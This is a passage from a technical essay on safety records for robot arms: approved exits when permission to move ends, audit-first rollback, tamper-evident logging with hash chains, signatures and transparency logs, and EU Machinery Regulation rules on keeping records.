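| When permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Arm moving with an empty gripper | Stop on the path and hold position |
| Part in the gripper, outside the box | Put the part on the reject tray, then stop |
| Part halfway into the box | Finish the insertion, release the part, withdraw straight up |
| Arm already rolling back | Stop and wait for a person |

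In two of these cases the arm keeps handling the part after it has lost permission to work. That is defensible only if a named person approved the exit beforehand and the exit has a time limit. No exit may delay a protective stop or an emergency stop. If somebody breaks the light curtain while the arm is moving to the reject tray, the arm stops where it is, still holding the part.

Gill-Lakhowal's test is to withdraw authority at random points and compare what the machine does with the approved exit plan. Random timing is useful because engineers tend to test the moments they have already thought about, but it can miss short stages. Suppose a packing cycle takes 8 seconds and the gripper needs 0.2 seconds to release a part, which is 2.5% of the cycle. The chance that 60 random withdrawals all miss the release is

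$$0.975^{60} \approx 0.22$$

It takes 119 withdrawals to have a 95% chance of hitting the release at least once. Running a fixed number of tests at random moments within each stage would require fewer.

The test should also measure how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator. Gill-Lakhowal includes this in a list of things to document. Policies often send motion in batches. If each batch lasts half a second and the motion controller always finishes the one it has, an arm moving at 250 mm per second can travel another 125 mm after the policy's permission is withdrawn. To distinguish this delay from a failure to comply, an auditor needs to know when permission was withdrawn and when the motion controller received the withdrawal. The other items on the list are who approved the exit and what authority existed throughout the action.

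### Audit-first rollback, step by step

Withdrawing a policy version leads to a version rollback, and the record of that rollback can also be false. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. A deployment program installs a new version of a robot skill and lets the robot use it for a short trial, which engineers call a canary. During the trial, a second program, which calculates the success rate, crashes on a timestamp without a time zone. The deployment log then records "failed", so an operator would assume that the robot is back on the old version when it is still using the new one.

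Cloud services often leave a half-finished update running, because a website with mixed versions still serves its visitors and the operators can fix the update later. The researchers call this approach fail-open. They argue that it is wrong for robots, because a robot with a half-deployed grasping skill might move its arm unsafely before the operators fix it.

Their alternative works as follows:

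1. Before changing anything, the deployment program notes the current version and prepares a rollback function that can restore it.
2. It switches the robot to the new version. The state is now provisional, meaning that the version in use has changed but the log has no final record of it.
3. A deadline limits the provisional state. By then the program must either confirm the new version or roll it back.
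4. If an error occurs in the meantime, the program catches it and runs the rollback function.
5. Only after that attempt does it write the final record. The record is ROLLED_BACK if the function finished without an error, and FAILED if the function itself broke down.

The name "audit-first" is confusing because the program writes the final record last. The name means that the log takes precedence and the program has to make the running version match it. The exception is FAILED, which means that the running version may not match the log and a person has to check.

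The order of the last two steps is the most useful idea here. If a program writes "rolled back" before attempting the rollback and the attempt fails, the log is left with a false record of success.

Qin and colleagues compare their method to a saga with a single step and a single compensating action. They also let only one upgrade of a given skill run at a time, because two rollbacks at once could overwrite each other's work. A robot arm needs the same protection, so during a motion rollback the controller should reject motion commands from any other program, but it must still carry out every stop.

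Other parts need changing before they suit an arm. The software treats the absence of an error as proof of success, but an arm has joint sensors that can check the result directly. The software also rolls back automatically when the deadline passes. For an arm, this could be dangerous if someone has stepped into the return path, so it is safer to stop and ask a person. The motion record also needs "partial" as an outcome because an arm, unlike a version number, can stop anywhere between the old state and the new one.

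An arm's recorder should also write an entry when a rollback begins. If the computer fails partway through, an auditor can at least see that the rollback started but has no recorded end.

### What the 1,200 trials established

The researchers tested the method by deliberately causing faults at 12 points. Four were in the program that measures the new version's success, four in the rollback function, and four in the step that writes to the job record. They ran 50 trials at each point with the audit-first rule and 50 without it, for a total of 1,200. The version without the rule was identical except that it skipped the rollback and wrote FAILED immediately.

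A trial counted as consistent if the final record agreed with the version in use. All 600 trials were consistent with the rule, compared with 200 of 600 with the fail-open version of the rule.

| Where the fault occurred | Result with the rule | Consistent | Result without the rule | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the new version | ROLLED_BACK, old version in use | 200 of 200 | FAILED, new version in use | 0 of 200 |
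| Rollback function | FAILED, new version in use | 200 of 200 | FAILED, new version in use | 200 of 200 |
| Writing to the job record | ROLLED_BACK, old version in use | 200 of 200 | FAILED, new version in use | 0 of 200 |

The score of 600 out of 600 means that the record was consistent with the outcome in every trial, including those where the rollback failed. In a third of the trials, the new version was still in use at the end, and the record correctly read FAILED.

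The scoring is also uneven, because it counts "FAILED, new version in use" as consistent when the rollback function was broken and as inconsistent everywhere else. If FAILED means only that the state is unknown and someone must check it, all 1,200 records were accurate. If it means that the old version is back, the rule scores 400 out of 600 and the fail-open version scores zero. It would be fairer to say that the rule restored the old version in 400 of 600 trials and the fail-open version never did.

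Even that contrast follows largely from the design, since a program that skips the rollback can't restore anything. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this for the 400 inconsistent fail-open trials. They also explain that each fault point forces the program down a fixed path, so any correct implementation would produce the same counts. Repeating a fixed path 50 times adds little evidence, and the paper's 95% confidence interval of 99.4% to 100% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The experiment is better read as 12 test cases, all of which the program passed.

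In the trials, the program followed its own rule at every point and never got stuck in the provisional state. The rule added almost no time, with the median trial taking 63 ms with it and 60 ms without it, although these trials used a 300 ms canary instead of the 30-second one used in production. When the rollback function failed, the FAILED record included both the original error and the rollback's own error, which gives the operator a starting point for diagnosis.

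The researchers built the system to upgrade skills on a Franka Panda arm, but the trials ran inside one software process and tested only version rollback, with no arm retracing a path. The faults were all errors that a running program can catch. If the operating system kills the process or the power fails between the rollback and the final record, the log keeps an unfinished entry that a person has to sort out. Preventing that requires storage that survives a crash.

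The paper also proposes a design for fleets, but nobody has built it yet. Each robot keeps its own log, and a coordinator instructs the robots to keep the new version only if all of them report a successful canary. A robot that has passed its canary stays in the provisional state until the coordinator sends its instruction. If the coordinator is down for a long time, this wait conflicts with the deadline in step 3.

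### How well recovery works in simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* deals more directly with robot motion, though still without a physical robot. Qin and colleagues simulated a UR5e arm on a mobile base and injected faults such as failed grasps, blocked paths and excessive force. They compared their supervising software with several alternatives, running 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task.

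| Measure | Supervising software | Safety checks inside each skill | No supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected during a motion | 61.3% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe continuation after a violation | 22.2% | 64.9% | 100% |
| Successful recovery | 90.7% | 58.0% | 33.4% |
| Successful rollback | 53.3% | 41.1% | 0% |

For a rollback record, the 53.3% figure matters more than the 90.7% recovery figure in the paper's abstract, because recovery can also mean trying again, switching to a less risky mode or handing over to a person. A log entry that reads "recovered" is therefore weak evidence that the robot rolled anything back.

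The researchers give two reasons for the low rollback figure. Some skills, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to reverse, and for the rest, rollback succeeds in 88% to 92% of attempts. These numbers would mean that only about 60% of the attempts involved a skill that could roll back. A company could usefully list which of its own robot's skills can be reversed before relying on rollback as a safety measure.

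The 61.3% detection rate mainly reflects an input to the simulation. The researchers gave the monitor a fixed chance of noticing each violation, which was 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the setting and averaged 60%. That choice also explains much of the fall in unsafe continuation. Unsafe continuation rose to 79.6% when the chance was set to zero and disappeared when the chance was set to 100%. These results don't show how often a real sensor would notice a problem.

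The detection rate was lowest for people near the robot, at 24.8%, partly because the monitor was designed to ignore them except in the shared-workspace setting. An arm rolling back towards a person needs the light curtain as much as one that is packing.

The simulated timing is another reason for caution. The mean recovery time was 0.169 seconds, less than half the time the packing cell's arm needs just to stop. A real arm could hardly retrace a path in that time, so the figure probably describes a modelled event rather than a physical movement.

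### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare robots on recovery and record-keeping as well as task completion. All three papers come from the same research programme, so they don't confirm each other independently.

The recovery score measures whether a robot handles a fault locally where it can, calls for help when it should, and follows its rules both during recovery and as conditions deteriorate. The researchers tested four simulated systems in 125 household scenarios, 25 of which involved faults such as a missed grasp or a blocked path. All four scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on recovery, yet they finished only 44% to 48% of their tasks in the 25 fault scenarios.

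A robot can evidently get a near-perfect score without recovering, because the score can't yet distinguish good recovery from harmless repetition. Qin and colleagues explain that a system that just keeps retrying rarely breaks a rule, and they conclude that the scenarios don't test recovery hard enough.

The accountability score separates the systems much better, with results from 0.39 to 0.98. It combines how well a system handles human intervention with the quality of its audit trail. An auditor should be able to trace who requested an action, which robot carried it out, what check it passed and whether a person intervened, and the benchmark counts the missing links. In one example, two kitchen robots both deliver a mug, but one has opened a restricted cabinet without approval. That robot scores 0.6 for audit completeness because the permission decision is missing, while the other scores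 1.0.

Counting the required links in a record helps find gaps. It is less useful for detecting false entries, because a record can have every required link and still contain "rolled back" for an arm that never returned to its earlier position.

### The packing cell's rollback

In the invented packing cell, the protective stop interrupts the arm while it is carrying a part from the parts tray to a box. During the stop, somebody moves a tote (a plastic carrying box) to make room and leaves it where the arm passed a few minutes earlier. After the reset, the policy sends the arm back along its recorded path at 100 mm per second.

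The path is 640 mm long. After 440 mm the gripper touches the tote, and the motion controller detects the resistance and halts the arm. The remaining 200 mm of the path are curved, so the tool is 180 mm from its target in a straight line.

| Field | False record | True record |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Retry" | Policy request, after the light curtain stop interrupted the motion |
| Authority | Blank | Standing permission to retry, no individual approval |
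| Target state | "Start position" | Six joint angles above the parts tray, part in the gripper |
| Return-path check | "Clear" | Clear on a camera image from before the stop, no later check |
| Path commanded | Blank | Recorded path in reverse, 640 mm at 100 mm per second |
| State reached | "Start position" | Tool 180 mm from the target, part still in the gripper, measured at standstill |
| Effects left behind | "None" | Contact with a tote, its movement and contents not checked |
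| Outcome | "Rolled back" | Partial |

The record can be false without anyone lying. The rollback program sent its last command, received no error and copied the target into "state reached". The motion controller had registered the contact, but nobody had programmed it to send that information to the rollback program. The entry "clear" was accurate when the camera took the image, but the record omits an important detail, the image's age.

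Somebody who relies on that record might start the next packing cycle while the gripper is still pressed against the tote. The halt was correct and needs its own stop record, labelled as a motion controller stop with no performance level (PL) claimed. The mistake was reusing the old image, because a new one taken after the reset would probably have shown the tote.

An auditor can still expose the false record if the motion controller kept its joint data. The final joint angles won't match the target. The duration will also be too short, because moving 640 mm at 100 mm per second takes at least 6.4 seconds and the arm stopped after about 4.4.

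If a technician later frees the arm and guides it over the last 180 mm by hand, that is a separate intervention with its own record. The outcome of the rollback remains "partial".

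## Protecting the records against loss and rewriting

An auditor can expose a false rollback record by comparing it with the joint data, but only if that data still exists and nobody has changed it. Data may be lost by accident if the power fails while the arm is braking, or if the recorder crashes after a movement and before it saves anything. Somebody may also deliberately delete a record, alter a number, or rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

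A log's owner usually has the best opportunity to rewrite it. The company that runs the packing cell would look better if the log recorded its 420 ms stop as 350 ms. Outsiders can have motives too. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, describes a manufacturer that attacks a rival's software e-stop to halt production, and calls for tamper-resistant logs so that investigators can trace such a stop to its origin.

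### Power loss and crashes

When a program saves a record, the operating system often reports success while the data is still in memory. If the power fails in the next few seconds, the record is lost. The recorder therefore has to flush each important entry to permanent storage before treating it as saved. Some drives report a flush as finished too early, so the builder should choose a drive with power-loss protection and test it by cutting its power.

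The power can also fail halfway through a write. If every record starts with its length and ends with a checksum, the recorder can detect a half-written record when it restarts. It should keep the fragment and mark it as incomplete, since it may be the only trace of the last stop. New records should only be added at the end of the file, because a power failure during an overwrite can destroy both the old version and the new one.

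The reserve supply can be small. A recorder that draws 5 watts needs 10 joules to run for two seconds, enough for the packing cell's 420 ms stop and about a second and a half of writing. A capacitor of $C$ farads that discharges from $V_1$ to $V_2$ volts delivers

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}C\,(V_1^2 - V_2^2)$$

so a 0.2-farad capacitor that runs down from 12 to 6 volts delivers 10.8 joules. A real design needs more than that, because capacitors weaken with age and the joint sensors need power as well.

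A crash between an action and its record is harder to handle. It can leave an entry for a motion that never happened if the recorder writes first, or a motion with no entry if the recorder writes afterwards. Separate opening and closing entries solve this for planned motions such as rollbacks, because a missing closing entry marks the outcome as unknown.

### Why recording must never hold up a stop

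A safety controller can't delay a stop until the opening entry is recorded. If the packing cell's controller spent 30 ms signing a record before switching its outputs off, the validated 350 ms stop would take 380 ms, 5 ms longer than the light curtain's position allows. Waiting for a server's reply could take seconds.

The safety controller should therefore switch its outputs first and put the bare facts in a small buffer. A separate recorder can then collect, sign and store them. If the recorder has crashed and the buffer is full, the safety controller should discard entries but keep advancing the sequence number, so that the gap shows how many are missing.

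After each stop, the record briefly exists only in memory that a power failure would wipe. A stop counter in the safety controller's permanent memory can reveal such a loss. If the counter stands at 212 and the log contains 211 stops, an auditor knows that one record is missing, though not what was in it. The counter also helps detect deliberate deletion, because a log that somebody has cut short can look just like one interrupted by a power failure.

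### A hash chain worked by hand

A digest, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a record of any length. With a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, even a tiny change to the record gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same one. In a hash chain, each digest also covers the digest before it. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, write this as

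$$Y_i = H(M_i \,\|\, Y_{i-1})$$

where $M_i$ is record number $i$, $Y_i$ is its digest, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, so this example uses a toy function and one number from each record. The function multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the number and keeps the remainder after division by 997:

$$Y_i = (31 \times Y_{i-1} + M_i) \bmod 997, \qquad Y_0 = 1$$

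In the packing cell, the stop time was 420 ms, the button was pressed at 900 ms, and the rollback missed its target by 180 mm.

| Record | Number | Calculation before division | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protective stop | 420 | 31 × 1 + 420 = 451 | 451 |
| 2. Emergency stop press | 900 | 31 × 451 + 900 = 14,881 | 923 |
| 3. Rollback | 180 | 31 × 923 + 180 = 28,793 | 877 |

If a forger changes 420 to 350, the first digest should be 381, but the stored one is still 451, so the check fails. If the forger also replaces 451 with 381, record 2 should have the digest 747 but still has 923. Correcting record 2's digest moves the mismatch to record 3, whose digest would have to change from 877 to 406. Deleting record 2 instead also makes the check fail, because record 3 would then follow the digest 451 and should have the digest 203, not 877.

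The Ethical Black Box draft does not link its records to one another. According to the documentation of *reg*, a 2026 open-source prototype of a robot recorder, the draft gives each record only its own checksum, so anyone can remove a run of records and the rest will still verify.

Somebody can easily cut off the end of a chain, and the rest will still verify. If they remove record 3, which describes the partial rollback, the file still contains records 1 and 2 with their correct digests, 451 and 923. Record 2 contains nothing about record 3 because the recorder wrote record 2 first.

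A forger can also recalculate every digest. The sequence 381, 747, 406 is a valid chain for a log with a 350 ms stop. The auditor can detect the forgery only if they already know that the last digest used to be 877, or if calculating a digest requires a secret that the forger doesn't have.

(The toy function is far too weak for real use. A forger could raise the first number by 1 and lower the second by 31, and every digest from record 2 onwards would stay the same.)

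### Keyed digests, signatures and keys that change

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a digest computed from the data and a secret key, so a forger without the key can't produce a valid one. But the same key creates and checks the code, so an auditor who can check the packing cell's records can also forge them, and the company could accuse the auditor of doing so.

A digital signature is created with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key but can't use that key to create one. Signatures suit a dispute between an operator, a supplier and an injured worker much better than MACs do, because nobody has to share a secret key with an opponent. MACs take less computing power, so a recorder could put a MAC on each record as it arrives and a signature on the latest digest every few seconds.

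In both cases, anyone who steals the secret key can rewrite the past. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, prevent this by changing the key after every entry. Leaving out a text label that they add to the hash, entry $j$ gets the code $Z_j$ and the next key follows from the current one:

$$Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

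The recorder then destroys $A_j$. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check the whole log. An intruder who takes over the packing cell's recorder after record 3 finds only $A_4$ and can't reverse the hash function to get the keys for records 1 to 3.

The scheme works only if the recorder destroys each key. This takes care on flash memory, because the chip may keep the old copy when software overwrites it. The scheme also can't protect anything the recorder writes after the intruder has taken over. Whoever holds the first key can forge the entire log, so if the packing company runs the trusted machine itself, changing keys will stop a technician who breaks in after the incident from forging the earlier records, but it won't stop the company from doing so.

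### When the last records disappear

Ma and Tsudik use the term "truncation attack" for the removal of records from the end of a log. They consider it realistic because an intruder most wants to delete the entries from just before the break-in. In the packing cell, this attack would delete the record of the failed rollback, which is the last one in the log.

Schneier and Kelsey's recorder writes a final entry when it closes a log and then destroys the key. Anyone who shortens the log later removes that entry too and can't forge a new one. But while the log is still open, the trusted machine can't determine how many entries it should have. Ma and Tsudik point out that quick checks can also miss tampering. An intruder with the current key can alter somewhat older records and still produce a valid code for the latest digest, so an auditor has to check the code on every record.

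Ma and Tsudik prevent truncation by folding each new signature into a single signature for the whole log and erasing the individual one. To drop the last record, a forger would have to extract its contribution from the combined signature, which should be infeasible. Without the individual signatures, checking one record alone takes a lot of computation, so Ma and Tsudik also describe a version that keeps them. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke two of Ma's combined-signature schemes, even though both came with security proofs.

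A simpler method is probably enough for a robot cell. The recorder can send its record count and latest digest to another machine every minute, even if nothing has happened, and again after every stop. Nobody can then remove more than the last minute of records unnoticed, and a missing message is a reason to investigate. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that recorders exchange digests and enter them in each other's logs. A forger who wanted to shorten the packing cell's log would then have to alter the neighboring cell's log too.

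All these methods detect deletion but do not prevent it, and proof that a record once existed is little use to an auditor who needs to know what was in it. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommend write-once storage, or even a paper printout. A second copy in another building serves the same purpose in practice.

### When the owner signs the whole history again

If the packing company owns the recorder, the neighbouring recorder and every key, it could change 420 to 350, delete the rollback entry, recalculate all the digests and sign everything again. The altered log would pass every check that uses only the log and its keys. The defence is to give the latest digest to somebody the company doesn't control before the company has any reason to falsify the log.

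That person can be a witness, such as an insurer who stores the number. RFC 3161, an internet standard for timestamps, formalizes this arrangement. The recorder sends a digest to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the digest and the time. One token for the latest digest covers every earlier record in the chain, and the authority never receives the records.

The token proves that the log existed by a certain time, but not when the stop happened. The company could also write a true log and a false one on the same day, get tokens for both, and later produce whichever it prefers.

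A transparency log makes this harder because it keeps one public or shared sequence of entries that outsiders can check. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general design known as SCITT, short for supply chain integrity, transparency and trust. It works in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as the packing company, signs a statement.
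2. A transparency service checks the statement's metadata against its registration policy.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
4. The service returns a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

SCITT documents call this proof a receipt, which is confusing because other projects use the word for the signed event record itself.

Such logs commonly arrange their digests in a tree, where each digest covers the two below it. About 20 digests are then enough to prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million. Auditors mainly have to watch for equivocation, where the service gives different people conflicting versions of the log. If the service keeps one consistent log and the company registers both the true and false versions of its records under the cell's name, an auditor will find both. If the company registers only the false version, it can still escape detection, so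 the recorder should register digests automatically and on a fixed schedule.

Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarization. The service applies its policy to the metadata but does not interpret the statement itself, so the issuer may encrypt it. Registration therefore does not show that a recorded stop time is correct.

The architecture became a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), RFC 9943, in June 2026. Related specifications were still unfinished in late November, according to the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The interface for submitting statements was with the RFC Editor for publication. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one format for inclusion proofs on 17 December, and a second format had just appeared as a draft.

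The list also has 39 related documents, many of them individual drafts about AI agents. Anybody can submit an individual draft, so these have no formal status as standards. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) proposes that the agent's operator sign the records and an independent evidence custodian run the transparency service. This split would also suit a robot cell. Wilder (2026), in *Physical-Site Engagement Receipt*, comes closer to robots by describing signed records of physical work at a specific site, which auditors can check offline. The records include evidence from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. This evidence can support claims about the software that produced a record, but not about whether a robot arm came to rest.

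### Who should hold which key

After the packing cell's slow stop, the policy's supplier might blame the safety controller, while the controller's manufacturer blames the policy for moving the arm too fast. If one program signed all the records, whoever controls that program could have forged them to support either claim.

The two sides should therefore sign separately, each with a key that the other can't access. The supplier's signature covers what the policy requested, and the safety controller's covers which input changed and when the outputs switched off. If each side's records also include the other's latest digest, neither side can re-sign its own history without the other's cooperation.

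Many safety controllers can't produce digital signatures, and adding this function could require reassessing the safety program. A separate module can read the controller's signals and sign what it reads. The module should keep its signing key in a chip that never releases the key, so a thief would have to take the chip to use the key. The module signs only the signals it receives, so a wiring fault between it and the controller could still put a wrong entry in the log.

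### The reg prototype

*reg* implements a version of this separation for a simulated arm that moves in two dimensions. Before the arm moves, the policy declares the region it will stay in and for how long. An independent check then compares each command with the permitted region and issues a verdict, such as allowing or limiting the command. The declarations and verdicts form separate hash chains, each under its own key. This is a good idea for learned policies in particular, because an auditor who can't read a policy's reasons can at least compare its motion with what it declared.

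In the documentation's sample incident, the policy declared a region of 0.83 square metres at 3.0 seconds for the next half second. The check refused all 51 commands between 3.0 and 4.0 seconds. The chains contained 262 records and verified with no breaks. The earliest refused command was at 2.1 seconds, so an auditor should start before the reported time of the incident. The log doesn't record how far outside the region each command was, so a 1 mm overrun looks the same as a 300 mm one.

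When the log closes, a second keyholder at the same site can witness it by signing the last digest of each chain. The witness's key must be different from the two that sign the records. If somebody later rebuilds the log, its recalculated digests won't match the ones the witness signed. The project leaves out RFC 3161 timestamps and transparency logs because both need a network connection when the log closes, and so that auditors can check a log years later without any outside service. The second reason is weak because an auditor can check a stored timestamp token offline with the authority's certificates. The recorder could also request the token when the network is next available.

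The project's documentation is unusually open about what is missing:

- Both keys are in the same process, so that process can forge either side of the exchange.
- The keys stay the same throughout a run, so anyone who steals them can re-sign all of it.
- The policy is a scripted movement, and the simulator supplies the exact positions of people and objects.
- The log doesn't identify the policy's software version.
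- It contains personal data, and the project hasn't addressed the duties that follow from this.

The signatures in *reg* are also keyed digests, so anyone who can check them can forge them. For emergency stops, the most serious gap is that the log can't store a passivation (a switch to a safe state after a fault) or the acknowledgement that ends it, so an auditor can't find out from the log who cleared such a stop.

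### What six months of records would take up

The *reg* project estimates that its records would take up 264 GB per robot for six months, the minimum retention period it takes from the EU AI Act. It compares this with 182.5 TB of sensor logs, about 691 times as much. The 264 GB figure is based on the prototype's measured output with a simulated control loop running 50 times a second. The sensor figure is an unmeasured assumption of 1 TB a day for 182.5 days.

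The comparison also depends heavily on what the sensor logs contain. A terabyte a day is plausible for a robot with several cameras, but *reg*'s log is about 40 times larger than a compressed copy of the simulator's state data, which has no images. The packing cell's joint history takes about 120 kilobytes per ten seconds, so six months of it would fit in about 189 GB, less than *reg*'s declarations and verdicts take up. The 264 GB figure also assumes a time resolution of plus or minus one second, which is too coarse to distinguish a 350 ms stop from a 420 ms one.

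Keeping only the ten seconds before each stop takes far less storage. Even if the packing cell's operators press the button 24,000 times in six months, that data comes to less than 3 GB. Camera images would add much more, but storage cost is not a good reason to leave out the joint data and the safety controller's entries.

### What receipts for software agents add

Two frameworks from 2026 record more than *reg* does about why an action was allowed. Both are for software agents, which take actions such as sending a payment or publishing a page.

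*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a service that checks each proposed action against three sources of rules: the permissions delegated to the agent, the owner's signed rules of conduct, and a description of what the action does on the target site. AgentBound applies the strictest result. In one example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but a person must approve it first because the owner's rules require a review. The agent signs the resulting receipt, and AgentBound then signs the receipt and the agent's signature together.

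*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a certificate that covers five checkpoints. The system decides whether the action is admissible, opens a record, notes what the agent was assuming, waits for any approval and records the outcome. The certificate also shows whether the approval could have stopped the action. Many logs would mark a payment "approved" whether a person approved it before it went out, and so could have stopped it, or only received a report afterwards.

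| | AgentBound | Proof-Carrying Agent Actions |
|---|---|---|
| What the record covers | The action, the exact rule versions, each judgment, the outcome | The action, the agent's assumptions, approvals, the outcome, evidence from the host system |
| Protection against changes | Signatures by the agent and the service | A digest of the record, with optional outside attestations |
| What an auditor can recalculate | The decision, from the stored rules | The record and risk result, to find missing evidence or changed rules |
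| Published results | None yet | 96 runs on a private benchmark |

Wang reports that his system chose the expected route in all 96 runs, but he withholds the scenarios and thresholds, so nobody else can check the score. He got a more useful result by switching off the system's integrity component. The decisions stayed exactly the same, but the share of actions with a complete proof fell from 100% to 70.8%.

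He also measures receipt completeness, the share of expected stages for which a receipt arrived. It was only 0.516, because some of the tested systems couldn't observe actions until after the fact. A robot cell could use the same measure. For the packing cell's protective stop, an auditor might expect entries for the controller input, the outputs, the drive confirmation and standstill. The cell has no drive confirmation, so it scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The list of expected entries has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise a company could reach 1.0 by deleting the drive confirmation from it.

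AgentBound's most useful feature for a robot is the link to exact rule versions. An auditor could use it to recalculate whether the packing cell's policy had permission to start its rollback under the rules in force that day. No one can rerun the rollback itself to check it, however, because the tote is no longer where it was. A signed permission for a 640 mm path would be the same whether the arm completed the path or stopped against a tote after 440 mm.

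Both frameworks also record refused actions, and Wang's system issues a "non-execution proof" when an action didn't go ahead. Blocking a payment request generally prevents the payment, but a robot arm can keep moving after the outputs switch off. In the packing cell, the arm moved for another 395 ms, so a non-execution proof issued at switch-off would have been wrong during that time.

AgentBound assumes that its check always finishes before the action starts, that nobody has compromised the signing keys, and that the receipts go into an append-only log. Checking first is right for a rollback, which can wait for permission, but it would be dangerous for an emergency stop. A robot builder who adopts either framework therefore has to exempt every stop from its approval steps and record the stop afterwards.

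### An intact record can still be false

In the mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes Kelsey as warning that the logs he and Schneier had designed work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

The packing cell's false rollback record would pass every check described here. The recorder could sign the record, link it into the chain and have the latest digest timestamped, and each step would preserve the false "Start position". The signatures might even make matters worse, because people tend to trust a record that has visibly passed a security check.

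Signing the data closer to its source helps. If the motion controller signs its measured joint angles and the policy's software signs its own report, the auditor can compare two protected accounts and see where they conflict. Only a separate instrument or an inspection of the cell would reveal a badly calibrated joint sensor.

Anyone who finds a false record should leave it unedited and add a correcting record that contains the digest of the original, the measured distance of 180 mm, their own name and the time of the correction. The auditor can then work out how long the cell ran while its operators relied on the wrong entry.

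## How long records must be kept and who may demand them

A signed and corrected log helps an auditor only if it still exists and the auditor has a right to see it. European Union law sets minimum periods for keeping a few kinds of robot record. Its machinery law gives access to the authorities that check whether machines are safe to sell, while its product liability law gives access to injured people who sue. Data protection law limits how long a company may keep anything that identifies a worker, so a company can break the law by keeping a record too long or deleting it too early.

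### The five-year log of safety software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, confirms this date in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Machines that reached the market before then stay under the directive, which has no comparable logging rules, unless someone later substantially modifies them.

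Annex III of the regulation sets the health and safety requirements for a machine's design. Section 1.2.1 requires a "tracing log", which must cover the data from any "intervention" as well as each version of the safety software that somebody uploads once the machine is on the market or in service. The log must be "enabled for five years after such upload".

The regulation probably doesn't require this log to hold five years of emergency stops. Article 3 defines 38 terms but not "intervention". Section 1.1.9 of the annex uses the word for interference with software or hardware, while section 1.6.4 uses it for an operator's work on the machine. The first meaning fits a log of software versions much better. On that reading, the log would record a technician's change to a safety setting but not a worker's use of the emergency stop button.

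The five-year period starts at an upload, so it is unclear when it starts for an intervention without one. Read literally, the requirement also excludes the version installed at delivery, because the log covers only later uploads. If the packing cell's builder replaces the original safety program after a month, an auditor may have to look for the original in the technical file. Under Article 10, the manufacturer must keep that file for at least ten years, and it should contain the validation report with the 350 ms stop time.

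Rolling back the safety program presumably also counts as an upload, with its own entry and its own five-year retention period. The packing policy carries out no safety function, so rolling it back does not count.

### One year of safety decisions

Section 1.2.1 has a further rule for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must record "data on the safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems and retain it for one year after collection.

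The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. The rule could cover only systems that continue to learn after delivery, or it could cover any behaviour that comes from machine learning, including that of a network whose parameters never change in service. The broader reading is safer to design for, because a builder who wrongly adopts the narrow one will have no records to produce.

If the packing policy makes the cell "self-evolving", the rule could also apply to decisions by the cell's ordinary safety controller, even if that controller is separate from the learned policy, because it also runs a program. The one-year record would then include the protective stop.

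Even then, the record might omit the most important number, the 420 ms stop time, because standstill is a physical result and not a decision. A builder could record only the decision and reasonably argue that this meets the requirement. The annex also doesn't specify a time resolution or a list of fields.

The same section requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A recorder that delays a stop while it writes an entry could therefore breach the regulation that made the recording necessary.

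### Evidence of changes to the software

Section 1.1.9, "protection against corruption", applies to machines with and without learned software. It requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and to protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show, at any time and in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely.

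It must also collect "evidence of a legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software" and of any change to the installed software or its configuration, so it must record authorised updates as well as break-ins. A similar duty covers hardware that gives access to critical software, such as a network module.

This last duty is wider than the five-year log because it isn't limited to safety software. A new version of the packing policy is a modification of software installed on the machine, so the machine should retain evidence of it. Section 1.1.9 gives no retention period, so an inspector could not cite one against a machine that overwrites the evidence after a week, even though that would defeat the purpose.

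A draft European standard, prEN 50742, may fill in some of the detail. It covers protection against corruption, including how to design logs and collect evidence, and refers to ISO 13849 for definitions of safety-related software. Until it is final, manufacturers have to work out the format for themselves.

### The limit on who may use these logs

Both the five-year log and the one-year record exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with Annex III when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. An injured worker, an insurer or a customer's auditor can't use either provision to obtain the data.

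The word "exclusively" could mean that the company running the robot may not use the data for anything else, even its own accident investigation. It could also mean only that the regulation requires the data for this one purpose and leaves other recording to other laws. The second reading is more plausible, since it would be odd for a safety law to stop a company from learning why its robot arm braked late. A builder can avoid the dispute by keeping a separate incident record with its own stated purpose.

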